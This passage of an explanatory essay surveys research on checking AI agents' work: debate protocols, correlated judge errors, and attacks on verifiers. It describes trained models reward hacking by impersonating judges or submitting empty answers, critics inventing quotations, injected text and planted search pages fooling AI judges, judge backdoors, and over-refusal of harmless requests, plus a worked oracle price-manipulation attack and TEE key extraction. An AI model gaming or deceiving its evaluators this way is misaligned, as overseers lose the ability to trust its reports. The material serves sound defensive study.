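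*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the *prover*, still splits her claim into parts, but Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then pick a part and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she is right, and the reward is proportional to how far off Bob's probability is.

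Bob can now say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which fits his view that x isn't prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show that any of his probabilities is wrong by much. In general, Bob can find suitable probabilities with somewhat more computing than Alice uses, even if nobody can solve the parts. But the computing he needs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so each claim must split into only a few parts.

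The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of a good argument. She can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that if each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, for a small constant ρ. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least 50 of those 200 are wrong, which is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. An argument in which 100 steps all have to be right has a ρ of up to 100.

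The protocol rejects a correct argument if every available version of it is unstable. The client therefore turns down some good work, but this is safer than accepting bad work, and dishonest arguments still lose on average. An honest prover's guaranteed reward can also be tiny. For an argument split d times it is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 when ρ = 4 and d = 5. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

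### Experiments with weak judges

We can learn little from the theorems about how real judges behave. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports the largest recent test. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, each defending one of two statements. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it.

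| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People learned nothing from a single agent arguing for one side, so the improvement seems to come from hearing both. But the researchers had made sure that about half the people started with a false belief about the topic, and 57.6% is not much better than chance. Most models did far better without any debate. A client with a question like these would do better to ask Gemini 3 Flash, though its advantage may shrink on matters that weren't in its training data.

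Judges' accuracy may also depend on the kind of evidence they use. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges tended to be more accurate when they based their decision on physical evidence, although the sample was small.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results with models. They tested five pairs of a strong model and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. One copy of the strong model proposed an answer, and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. In three pairs, adding the critic clearly helped, mainly because the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than when it heard only the proposer.

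In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence made the judge do less checking itself. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time with only a proposer, but 16% to 31% of the time with a critic present. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited also contained the most capable models.

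Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement. A client can therefore ask one independent critic for one critique and skip the rest of the debate. Before relying on the critic, the client can test the critic and the judge separately on some jobs with known answers to see whether the critic does better than the judge.

Debate may be more useful for training agents than for checking finished work. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition maths, with a weaker Gemini model judging its answers. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell, as the model learned to win approval instead of solving problems. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

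Training a critic alongside the first agent raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed high. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, whether or not the answer was right, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, and letting the first agent reply made the judge more reliable. The judge's limits therefore still matter when two agents check each other. A later section covers deliberate attacks on judges.

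### Solutions written to be checked

Besides using critics to find flaws in an answer, a client can use a worker trained to write answers in which flaws are easier to spot. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes one way to train such a worker, using school maths problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is right. A stronger model, the prover, plays two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the game repeats.

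Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. But a model trained only to be correct solved more problems than one whose solutions also had to be easy to check.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver trains only to find correct solutions, and the translator rewrites them in a form the verifier can check. The paper proves that the best strategy in this game is to produce a translation that is checkable and faithful to the solver's answer, and it reports stable training without the drop in accuracy.

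The assumption about training is the main weakness when a client hires a stranger's agent. The client can't see whether the agent learned the helpful role or the sneaky one, and a good sneaky solution looks just like a helpful one. The client can still benefit from using a verifier trained against sneaky solutions, and perhaps from running the translator itself.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

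A client that uses neither a debate nor a specially trained worker can ask a judge model whether the work is good. The judge's accuracy depends heavily on the task. In tests by Elasky and colleagues, models that solved 60% to 74% of the programming and logic problems judged answers to them correctly 76% to 91% of the time. Research-level proofs, such as those in the study by Nie and colleagues, are much harder to judge.

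When judges err, they often accept wrong answers, which hurts the client. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, this accounted for 60% to 65% of the best three judges' mistakes. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked at science problems that a model had answered correctly by a shortcut, without the analysis the problem was meant to test. Judges tended to miss these shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves. They also differed in strictness, with Gemini and Claude each flagging 26% of the same 300 solutions and GPT-5.2 flagging 46%.

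A client can ask several verifiers to check the work, but this catches more faults only if the verifiers miss different ones. Suppose three verifiers each miss 10% of faults, and the client rejects the work if any of them objects. If their errors are independent, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they always miss the same faults, the three together still miss 10%, the same as one verifier alone.

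Real judges fall somewhere in between, but even a small shared blind spot accounts for most of the faults that all of them miss. Suppose all three verifiers miss the same 5% of faults, their other errors are independent, and each still misses 10% overall. Then 5.01% of faults get past all three. Adding a hundred more verifiers with the same blind spot couldn't bring this below 5%. Each extra verifier can also reject good work. If three verifiers each wrongly reject 10% of it independently, together they reject 27%, which is above the rate of about 22% at which honest workers in the $10 example start losing money.

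*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far the errors of nine leading models coincide. The average correlation between two judges' errors was φ = 0.39, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The number of independent votes that k such judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

For nine judges, this gives about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

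*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reached a similar result with judges that score answers against written criteria. No panel of three or four judges clearly beat its best single member. In 82 of 83 cases where a cheaper type of model had been confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these may be errors in the reference labels, since a wrong label also makes every good judge look wrong.

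Mixing model families still helps somewhat, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites further evidence that related models share more errors. Carro and colleagues instructed roughly half of each panel of models to believe something false, then had the panel discuss a debate before deciding. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% for seven judges drawn from five models. For seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be chance. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, whether or not the majority was right, and forcing three copies to agree made them less accurate. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve any of the voting or discussion methods.

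Human judges gained more from voting. When the researchers combined people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. People cost more and take longer, but their mistakes may overlap less with the models'.

A single judge can also repeat an error across many answers to the same question. If a worker submits twenty versions of a report on a topic where the judge tends to miss mistakes, all twenty may pass. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found signs of this and points out that a larger panel doesn't solve it. The study instead picks one judge for each category of task.

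To find blind spots that its judges share, a client has to test the judges on work with known faults, because they won't disagree about faults they all miss. Suppose judge A misses 10 of 100 planted faults. Judge B also misses 10, including nine that A misses. Judge C misses 20, but only two that A misses. The client should pair A with C, which leaves two faults undetected instead of nine, even though B is the better judge on its own.

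## What happens when someone can manipulate what the verifier sees?

Tests with planted faults measure the mistakes that judges make by accident. A worker with something to gain can also cause mistakes on purpose by changing something the check reads, without having to find a flaw in the check itself.

We can write a check as a function V(s, o, e) of the specification s, the output o and the evidence e. If the check is sound, then

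V(s, o, e) = accept ⟹ o meets s, assuming that e is true.

The client also wants the work to do what it asked for in the real world. A passed check establishes this only if s is the client's own specification, o is the output the client will actually use, and e is true. An attacker that controls any one of the three can get bad work past a flawless check.

The conference organiser's program, for example, accepts an overcrowded schedule if the worker has raised the number of seats listed for Room 3 on the venue's web page. The check is quick partly because the program reads that number instead of measuring the room, which lets the worker fool it by changing the number. A proof that the program is correct wouldn't help, nor would a cryptographic proof that it ran properly, because both are already true. The organiser's specification is also correct, so this problem differs from the specification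 gap.

### How manipulation weakens deterrence

In the $10 example, honesty pays when the worker's expected loss from faking is at least the $7 it saves. Suppose now that manipulation deceives the check with probability m. The chance that a check catches a fake falls from d to d(1 − m), and the condition becomes

p × d × (1 − m) × (P + S) ≥ c − c′.

With a check that would otherwise catch every fake (d = 1), the client needs these audit rates:

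| How often manipulation works (m) | Audit rate needed with no stake | Audit rate needed with a $60 stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | None is enough | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | None is enough | 1 |
| 0.95 | None is enough | None is enough |

With the $60 stake, the client has to check every job once m reaches 0.9, and above that no audit rate deters the worker. The client may stop hiring before then, because at m = 0.6 it has to check a quarter of the jobs. If each check repeats the whole job for $8, this costs an average of $2 per job, which is all the client stood to gain. A larger stake can deter the worker at any m below 1, but at m = 0.99 it has to be $690 even if the client checks every job.

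A client that can't commit to an audit rate is worse off. At m = 0.9, each check catches only a tenth as many fakes, so with a 50-cent check, the share of fake work in the inspection game rises from 5% to 50% and the client loses money on average.

Repeating the check doesn't help if the second check reads the same altered page, because both then fail together. The same applies to a panel of judges, since even nine very different models share a weakness unrelated to their training if they all rely on one false page.

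Manipulation also costs the attacker something. If it costs a per job, honesty pays when

p × d × (1 − m) × (P + S) + a ≥ c − c′.

If manipulation always works, only its cost per job, a, deters the worker, so a has to be at least $7. But an attacker can often spread the cost over many jobs, because one altered page affects every check that reads it. Suppose a convincing false page costs $500 and works 90% of the time. At an audit rate of 0.1 with the $60 stake, the worker saves $7 on each fake and expects to lose only $0.70, so it recovers the $500 after 80 jobs. An attacker can also gain far more than the cost of the computing a worker skips, for instance if passing a check releases a loan. A client therefore has to compare the cost of manipulating its inputs with everything an attacker could gain by doing so.

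Outsiders can use the same method against honest workers. If a competitor changes Room 3 from 80 seats to 8 in the data the verifier sees, a good schedule fails, and its author loses the fee and the $60 stake, a total of $70. An honest job normally earns a profit of $2, so honest workers lose money on average, and leave, if this happens to more than about 3% of their jobs.

### The text of the output

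A program that checks a schedule reads only the talks, rooms and times, so a note at the bottom praising the schedule has no effect. But a judge model also reads the note, which could change its verdict. If a client has a judge model score a market report, the worker can add text unrelated to the market just to raise the score.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies on the security of judge models, including eight on attacks against them. Five of the eight altered only or mainly the text that the judge had to assess.

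| What the attacker altered | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few words added to the text | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 | Inflated scores, with success rates up to about 70% |
| Computer-optimised text added to one of several competing answers | Four open models | The judge picked that answer 89% to 99% of the time |
| Instructions inserted into the text or the judge's own prompt | Open models | 50% to 68% success on average |
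| The same | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 27% to 44% success |
| Emojis inserted into harmful text | Ten judges | Detection of harmful text fell by 12% on average, and from 71.9% to 3.5% for the worst judge |
| The whole answer replaced by a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase | GPT-4o, Claude 4 and others | The judge accepted the empty answer 80% of the time or more in the worst cases |

The success rates aren't directly comparable because some count raised scores and others count changed verdicts. The last row is the strangest, since those answers contained nothing to accept. According to the review, the judges tended to solve the problem themselves instead of assessing the answer. One model exploited this weakness during training, without any attacker, by submitting nearly empty answers.

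Keeping the judge model's identity secret offers only limited protection. Text optimised against the small open model Llama 3 8B also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet 88% of the time and on GPT-4 79% of the time. Judges of translations and other prose were much easier to manipulate than judges of maths and logic. This is a problem for clients because they have the fewest alternatives to a judge model when checking prose.

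Most of these judges are now old, and newer models may well resist the same attacks. The clearest evidence of this comes from code review. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs with one security flaw each and added comments falsely claiming, for example, that experts had already approved the code. Comments don't affect how a program runs, but a model reviewing the code can read them. Without comments, the five commercial models tested found 89% to 96% of the flaws, and the three open models found 53% to 72%. Across all eight models and 9,366 evaluations, the false comments changed detection rates by between −5 and +4 percentage points, which could be chance. Thornton tried more elaborate deceptions on only 30 of the programs, and they did no better than simple ones.

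Thornton suggests that code review is harder to manipulate because the flaw is visible to the model in the code, whereas the quality of a scientific paper is a matter of judgement. But Thornton's study used comments written in advance, without feedback from the models. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, tested an attacker that adapts. A model wrote working code containing a flaw that could crash the program, read the reviewing system's explanation of its verdict, and revised the code's comments for up to five rounds. On 125 flaws based on real ones, this method got more than 90% past each of four reviewing systems, and 100% past one.

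Adaptation explains at least part of the difference between the two studies, because simple fixed comments did much worse against the same four systems. The reviewing models also differed. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's four systems ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small specialised models, so their result doesn't show how well Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in Thornton's study, would resist an adaptive attacker. Still, a 90% success rate is the threshold at which the client with a $60 stake has to check every job. Conventional analysis tools, which don't rely on comments, could still detect the flaws.

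Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a real attempt to deceive AI reviewers. Cloudflare runs small programs for its customers and uses AI to look for abusive ones. In March 2026, its researchers found a program with thousands of lines of notices addressed to AI reviewers. They then added similar notices to 100 programs known to be malicious or abusive and had seven models review them. Detection averaged 53% when the notices made up only a tiny part of a file, compared with 67% without notices. It rose to 99% when they filled more than a quarter of a file, because the models took so many assurances as a sign of fraud.

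File size may explain some of that drop. Notices make up a smaller share of larger files, and the models were bad at reviewing large files regardless of the comments. They detected nearly all the abusive programs under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes. A worker that pads its output with harmless material may therefore gain more than one that tries to persuade the judge.

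### The specification and the reference values

A client that uses a judge model usually gives it a *rubric*, a list of criteria for good work. For a market report, the rubric is the specification. If the client copies the rubric from a public template, whoever maintains the template can change what counts as a good report.

One of the studies that Al Masoud and colleagues review tested this kind of change. The attacker could edit only the rubric's wording, not the judge or the answers. The edited rubrics reduced the judge's accuracy by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness. The judge still performed well on the standard test that its owner would use to validate it, and independent evaluators rated the edited rubrics as better than the originals. A client therefore can't reliably detect tampering by reading a rubric and judging whether it seems sensible.

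A software test is easier to read than a rubric, but a worker with access to the test can change it more directly. Philipp's agents, for example, could change specifications that were supposed to be frozen.

*Reference values* are the known values a verifier compares the output with, such as an answer key. Suppose a provider promises to run a large open model and sends a cryptographic proof with each answer. The client compares the provider's commitment with the model's fingerprint on a download page. If an attacker replaces that fingerprint with a smaller model's, the provider can run the smaller model, and every proof will be valid and the commitment will match. The statistical tests of endpoints have the same weakness, because an endpoint's answers will match the trusted source's if that source secretly runs the same smaller model.

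A judge model's reference values are less visible, because it learned what good work looks like from examples. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, an attacker that altered 1% of a judge's training data could triple the scores the judge gave to the attacker's own model. The attacker marked its answers with a hidden trigger, such as a rare word, and the judge learned to reward the trigger. A client that downloads a judge from a stranger can't rule this out by testing it on ordinary work, which doesn't contain the trigger.

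### Web pages and tool results

A client can look up the facts elsewhere instead of relying on the worker's claims. To check a market report on electric vans, the client's agent might search the web for sales figures and read the first ten results. But anyone can publish a web page, so the worker could have written some of those results.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents pass on such planted content as their own advice. They asked 13 models 44 questions about which product or service to use in health, finance, law and consumer technology. The agents' search system returned real results but replaced up to three of the ten with fabricated ones promoting the attacker's choice. None of the fabricated pages went online. On average, the models recommended the attacker's choice in 13.4% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did,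 GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%.

In the $10 example, a client without a stake can still deter faking that succeeds 30% of the time by checking every job, but at 31.4% no audit rate is enough. The test assumed that the attacker already had pages in the search results, so the true risk also depends on how hard it is to get them there. The models often moved towards the attacker's view without fully endorsing it. In the most effective type of attack, this happened in 15% of the cases counted as failures.

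The attack succeeded much more often when there were more apparently separate sources. With Gemini 3 Flash, one false page meant to suggest agreement succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Repeating the same page or placing it higher in the results didn't help the attacker. The models evidently responded to the number of sources without establishing whether they were independent. A client makes the same mistake when it treats nine similar judges as nine votes.

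Asking the same model to review its answer is unlikely to reveal the problem. On questions about consumer technology, models misled by the attack rated the credibility of their answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate judge rated those answers at 0.30.

Resistance to manipulation can also reduce completeness. In an additional test, the attacker promoted invented add-ons for AI agents. GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing them in 17 of 18 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But when there was no attack, Claude rejected a real agent platform or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases. An honest worker whose product is unfamiliar to such a verifier would lose its fee.

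Splitting a claim into smaller ones, as contract-first decomposition recommends, offers some protection but not much. In *Fact2Fiction*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked two fact-checking systems that break each claim into questions and search for evidence on each. An older attack, which aimed false evidence at the claim as a whole, reversed 57% of verdicts in a system that didn't split claims and 42% to 45% in the two that did. The researchers then built an attack that split claims the same way and planted evidence for each part. With planted items equal to 1% of the genuine evidence, or about eight items per claim, it reversed 42% of correct verdicts in one system and 46% in the other.

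The fact-checkers ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, so a current system might do better. He et al. and Wu and Nita-Rotaru both found that attackers were more successful when they could read the verifier's explanations. This creates a problem for the client, because an honest worker whose work fails a check needs an explanation to correct it or dispute the verdict.

Agents also get evidence from tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a search engine, a second agent that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. They then replaced the relevant part of each result with something plausible but false.

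| Tool | False result appeared in the final answer | The same, when the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The right-hand column is more worrying, because models need tools for things they don't know. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results. Four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted about half of the false search results overall, and 33% to 40% on questions they had answered correctly on their own. Some models resisted false results from one tool much better than from another. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, repeated 8% of the false calculations but 41% of the false search results.

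These rates are higher than those of Chen and colleagues, probably in part because Yang and colleagues rewrote the search results, while Chen and colleagues left at least seven of the ten untouched. An attacker will rarely control everything a search engine returns, but it can easily control everything its own agent returns when someone hires that agent. When the models had to answer questions about long documents that a second agent had read for them, they repeated that agent's false claims 95% of the time.

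The models often made extra tool calls after receiving a false result, and in their written reasoning they sometimes questioned it or even gave the right answer. They still reported the false result, rarely with a warning. In tasks that combined two tools, accuracy fell from about 98% to between 20% and 26% when both returned false results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) finds that agents can do worse with persistently misleading feedback than with none. A client might therefore do better to ignore badly compromised evidence.

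### False statements without instructions

An attacker can plant two kinds of content in text that a model will read. The first is an instruction, such as to approve the work, and the second is a false statement, which the model may believe. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* for police investigators who use AI to examine a suspect's devices. The suspect has controlled the evidence for years and has a strong motive to plant things in it. A hidden instruction works only on the model, but a fabricated chat log can also mislead a human investigator.

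Most defences target instructions planted in outside text. Some mark this text so that the model can tell it apart from its own instructions, and one such method cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. Others try to detect the planted instructions, but Breitinger and colleagues point out that there is no instruction to detect when the text contains only a false claim.

The search experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that false statements are now the larger problem, at least for search agents.

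| What the fabricated results contained | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction | 0.3% |
| A hidden false statement | 2.4% |
| A false statement only in the search summary, not on the page | 1.2% |
| One page that posed as an authority | 14.2% |
| Three seemingly independent sources that agreed | 24.8% |
| A supposed authority and two sources that cited it | 37.2% |

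He et al. saw a similar difference with an older model. When planted items equalled 8% of the genuine evidence, items containing instructions reversed 14% to 21% of verdicts, while simple false text reversed 42% to 43%. This is partly because a search for evidence about a claim is less likely to turn up an instruction than a relevant-looking falsehood.

For the client with the market report, a worker that orders the judge to approve is therefore easier to stop than one that invents a sales figure and publishes two pages to support it. The second worker gives no orders to detect, so the judge would have to find out that the pages are false, which may take as much effort as writing that part of the report. Thornton's result shows that false statements don't always work either, especially when the model can compare them with something it can see.

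### When "unverified" disappears

In a chain of agents, a later agent often relies on an earlier one's statement that something has passed a check. Suppose agent C sends agent B a supplier's bank details with the note "not yet verified", and B leaves out the note when it summarises the message for agent A. A's payment system then receives bank details from a known partner with no warning attached. No agent has made a false statement, and B's signature is genuine because it covers only what B sent.

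In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured how much such a note matters. He asked 11 models to approve or refuse actions, including 40 risky ones that would be fine with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Every request included a claim that someone had authorised the action, and Hu changed only how that claim was labelled.

| Model | Approved when marked "unverified" | Approved with no label | Approved when marked "verified" |
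|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

These models treated an unlabelled claim of authorisation almost exactly like a verified one. Several of the other models ignored the label "unverified" when a claim carried it. Qwen2.5 3B, for example, approved 4% of the risky actions when nobody claimed authorisation, and 99% when someone made a claim labelled "unverified".

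Hu then tested whether labels get lost in normal use. When models shortened messages to store them in memory, 36% to 90% of the notes lost the meaning of the warning, depending on the model. In a full chain, one model summarised the request, a second compressed it for storage, and a third decided whether to approve it. Approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, with no attacker involved.

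A better summariser kept the warning 98% of the time, but approval of risky actions still reached 43% to 48%. In the examples Hu examined, the summary mentioned the missing verification only in a separate remark, after stating that the action was authorised.

The label also made the three deciding models more cautious about everything instead of better at telling risky requests from safe ones. With the warning intact, they refused 47% to 100% of harmless requests. Most of the models were small, and a stronger one might use the label more sensibly. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the newer models in the study, showed the largest change.

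A dishonest worker can exploit this by marking an invented figure as unverified, which is true, and relying on the chain to drop the mark. If the client later complains, the worker can show its original message.

### The oracle problem

Blockchains faced the same problem before AI agents did. The computers that maintain a blockchain can check every calculation in a smart contract, but they can't observe a price, a flight delay or a delivery, so a service called an *oracle* supplies such facts. *ACon²* (2022) explains that a contract needs one agreed source so that all the computers reach the same result, and that this source becomes a point of failure that someone can manipulate. This is the *oracle problem*. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that attackers don't need to break a blockchain if they can corrupt the companies that supply its data.

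*SoK* (2021), a survey of financial services on blockchains, separates two cases. In one, an attacker tampers with the oracle so that it reports a price that doesn't exist. In the other, the oracle reports a real market price, but the attacker has manipulated the market. Better security for the oracle helps only in the first case.

Inverse Finance, a lending service, accepted its own token as security for loans and took the token's price from an automated exchange. An attacker pushed up the price on that exchange, then borrowed other assets against the token before traders could bring the price back down. The lending contract calculated the loan limit correctly from the inflated price it received, and Inverse Finance lost about $15 million.

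A simplified example shows what such an attack costs. Many automated exchanges hold a pool of two assets and set the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, so a token costs $1.

1. The attacker pays $1,000 into the pool. It now holds $2,000, so the number of tokens must fall to 500 to keep the product at one million. The attacker receives 500 tokens, and the price is now 2,000 / 500 = $4.
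2. The attacker deposits 5,000 other tokens, really worth $5,000, with a lender. At $4 each they appear to be worth $20,000. The lender allows loans of up to half that value, so the attacker borrows $10,000, which is all the money the lender has.
3. Other traders bring the price back to $1. The attacker keeps the loan and abandons the 5,000 tokens.

The attacker gains $10,000, gives up tokens worth $5,000, and loses $500 on the tokens it bought for $1,000, for a profit of $4,500. If the pool had held 100,000 tokens and $100,000, the attacker would have had to spend $100,000 to raise the price by the same amount. It would have lost $50,000 on those tokens once the price fell back, for a net loss of $45,000. The lender's contract and the oracle are the same in both cases, and only the cost of moving the price they use is different.

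According to the survey, the attacker in a case like Inverse Finance can lose heavily if other traders restore the price too soon. Planting a few web pages carries no comparable risk, and Chen and colleagues note that it requires no control over any respected website. The client, meanwhile, has to check where its sources come from and whether they are independent for every question it asks.

*Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* warns that contracts which treat all prices as equally reliable overreact in the markets that are cheapest to manipulate. A client that treats all web evidence alike makes a similar mistake. Thousands of pages record the population of France, but perhaps three mention last month's sales of a small van maker, so a few planted pages could outnumber the genuine ones. The client's own model is also less able to catch the error, since it probably never learned the true figure.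 Yang and colleagues found that models adopted false search results more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. Recent and obscure facts are also the ones a client is most likely to hire someone to find.

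## How can a verifier protect its inputs, and what does that cost?

The conference organiser's program reads room sizes from a web page that the worker can edit. The simplest remedy is for the venue to add a *digital signature* to its room list. The venue creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the worker changes Room 3 from 80 seats to 200, the signature check fails. The check takes less than a millisecond, so testing the schedule is still fast.

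A signature shows who vouched for the data, but the data may still be wrong, for example if the venue miscounted its seats. The worker may also hand over last year's signed list, so the list needs a date. The organiser must also get the venue's public key from someone other than the worker. *AEX* (2026) proposes signing the requests and answers that pass through a model service. Its records can similarly prove that a trusted issuer signed a particular answer to a particular request, but not that the answer is true or that the provider used particular weights.

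### Proving what a website returned

Most websites don't sign their pages. They encrypt the connection with a protocol called TLS, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that TLS doesn't sign the data it carries. The website and its visitor share secret keys, so a worker could invent a page and encrypt it exactly as the website would have. A worker's recording of its own connection therefore can't prove to anyone else what the website sent.

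TLSNotary, an open-source system, solves this by involving the verifier while the connection is open. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) compares the system's two modes. In MPC (*multi-party computation*) mode, the worker and the verifier each hold part of the keys and do the encryption together, so the worker can't forge the website's reply. In proxy mode, the verifier relays the encrypted messages between the worker and the website and keeps a copy. The worker then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the recorded messages came from a genuine connection and contain the page the worker shows. In both modes, the worker can hide parts of the page, such as an account number.

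TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives these times for a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte reply:

| Connection | MPC mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Home cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

MPC mode is slow mainly because the worker has to upload about 30 megabytes first. The size of the reply hardly affects the time if the worker can reveal all of it. According to TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), a fully revealed 51-kilobyte reply takes about as long as a 1-kilobyte one, but hiding even one byte of the 51-kilobyte reply adds about three seconds.

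Proxy mode fails if an attacker can redirect the verifier's connection to a fake website. In either mode, a client that has a third party act as verifier must trust that party not to collude with the worker. PSE's *TLSNotary* reports that the project has paused its work on TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol.

A client doesn't need these proofs for a public page, which it can download itself. They are more useful for pages that only the worker can open, such as the worker's bank balance. *VET Your Agent* (2025) applies them to AI agents, and the website can be a model developer's endpoint. A reseller could then prove to clients of a closed model that an answer came from the developer. But if the worker can edit the venue's page to list 200 seats, the proof of origin will be valid even if that number is false.

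### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. A worker can use one to run a model, or to fetch a web page and process it. *Remote attestation* lets a client check from a distance what is running inside:

1. The client sends a fresh random number, so that the worker can't reuse an old report.
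2. The chip hashes the software as it starts, and signs the hash and the number with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the version for AI servers, in which the processor and the graphics chip each supply a signed report. The client only has to check a few signatures, however large the job is. However, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a weakness in how some reference software handles the random number in the first step.

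Attestation also assumes that the owner can't extract the signing key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hobbyist can extract it with less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attackers' device sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. Current server chips always produce the same encrypted text for the same data at the same address. When the chip signs a report, it fills a table in memory and then reads entries from it in an order that depends on a secret number. The attackers recognise each entry by its encrypted form, so they can work out the secret number from the order of the reads and then use it to calculate the signing key.

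With that key, they could sign a report about any software on any machine, and the report passed Intel's check at the highest trust level. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA report as their own, which let them pass the check for a protected AI server while running everything unprotected. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

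A software update can't fix the encryption. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no countermeasures, because AMD's design never promised protection against physical attacks. Newer attacks have made matters worse:

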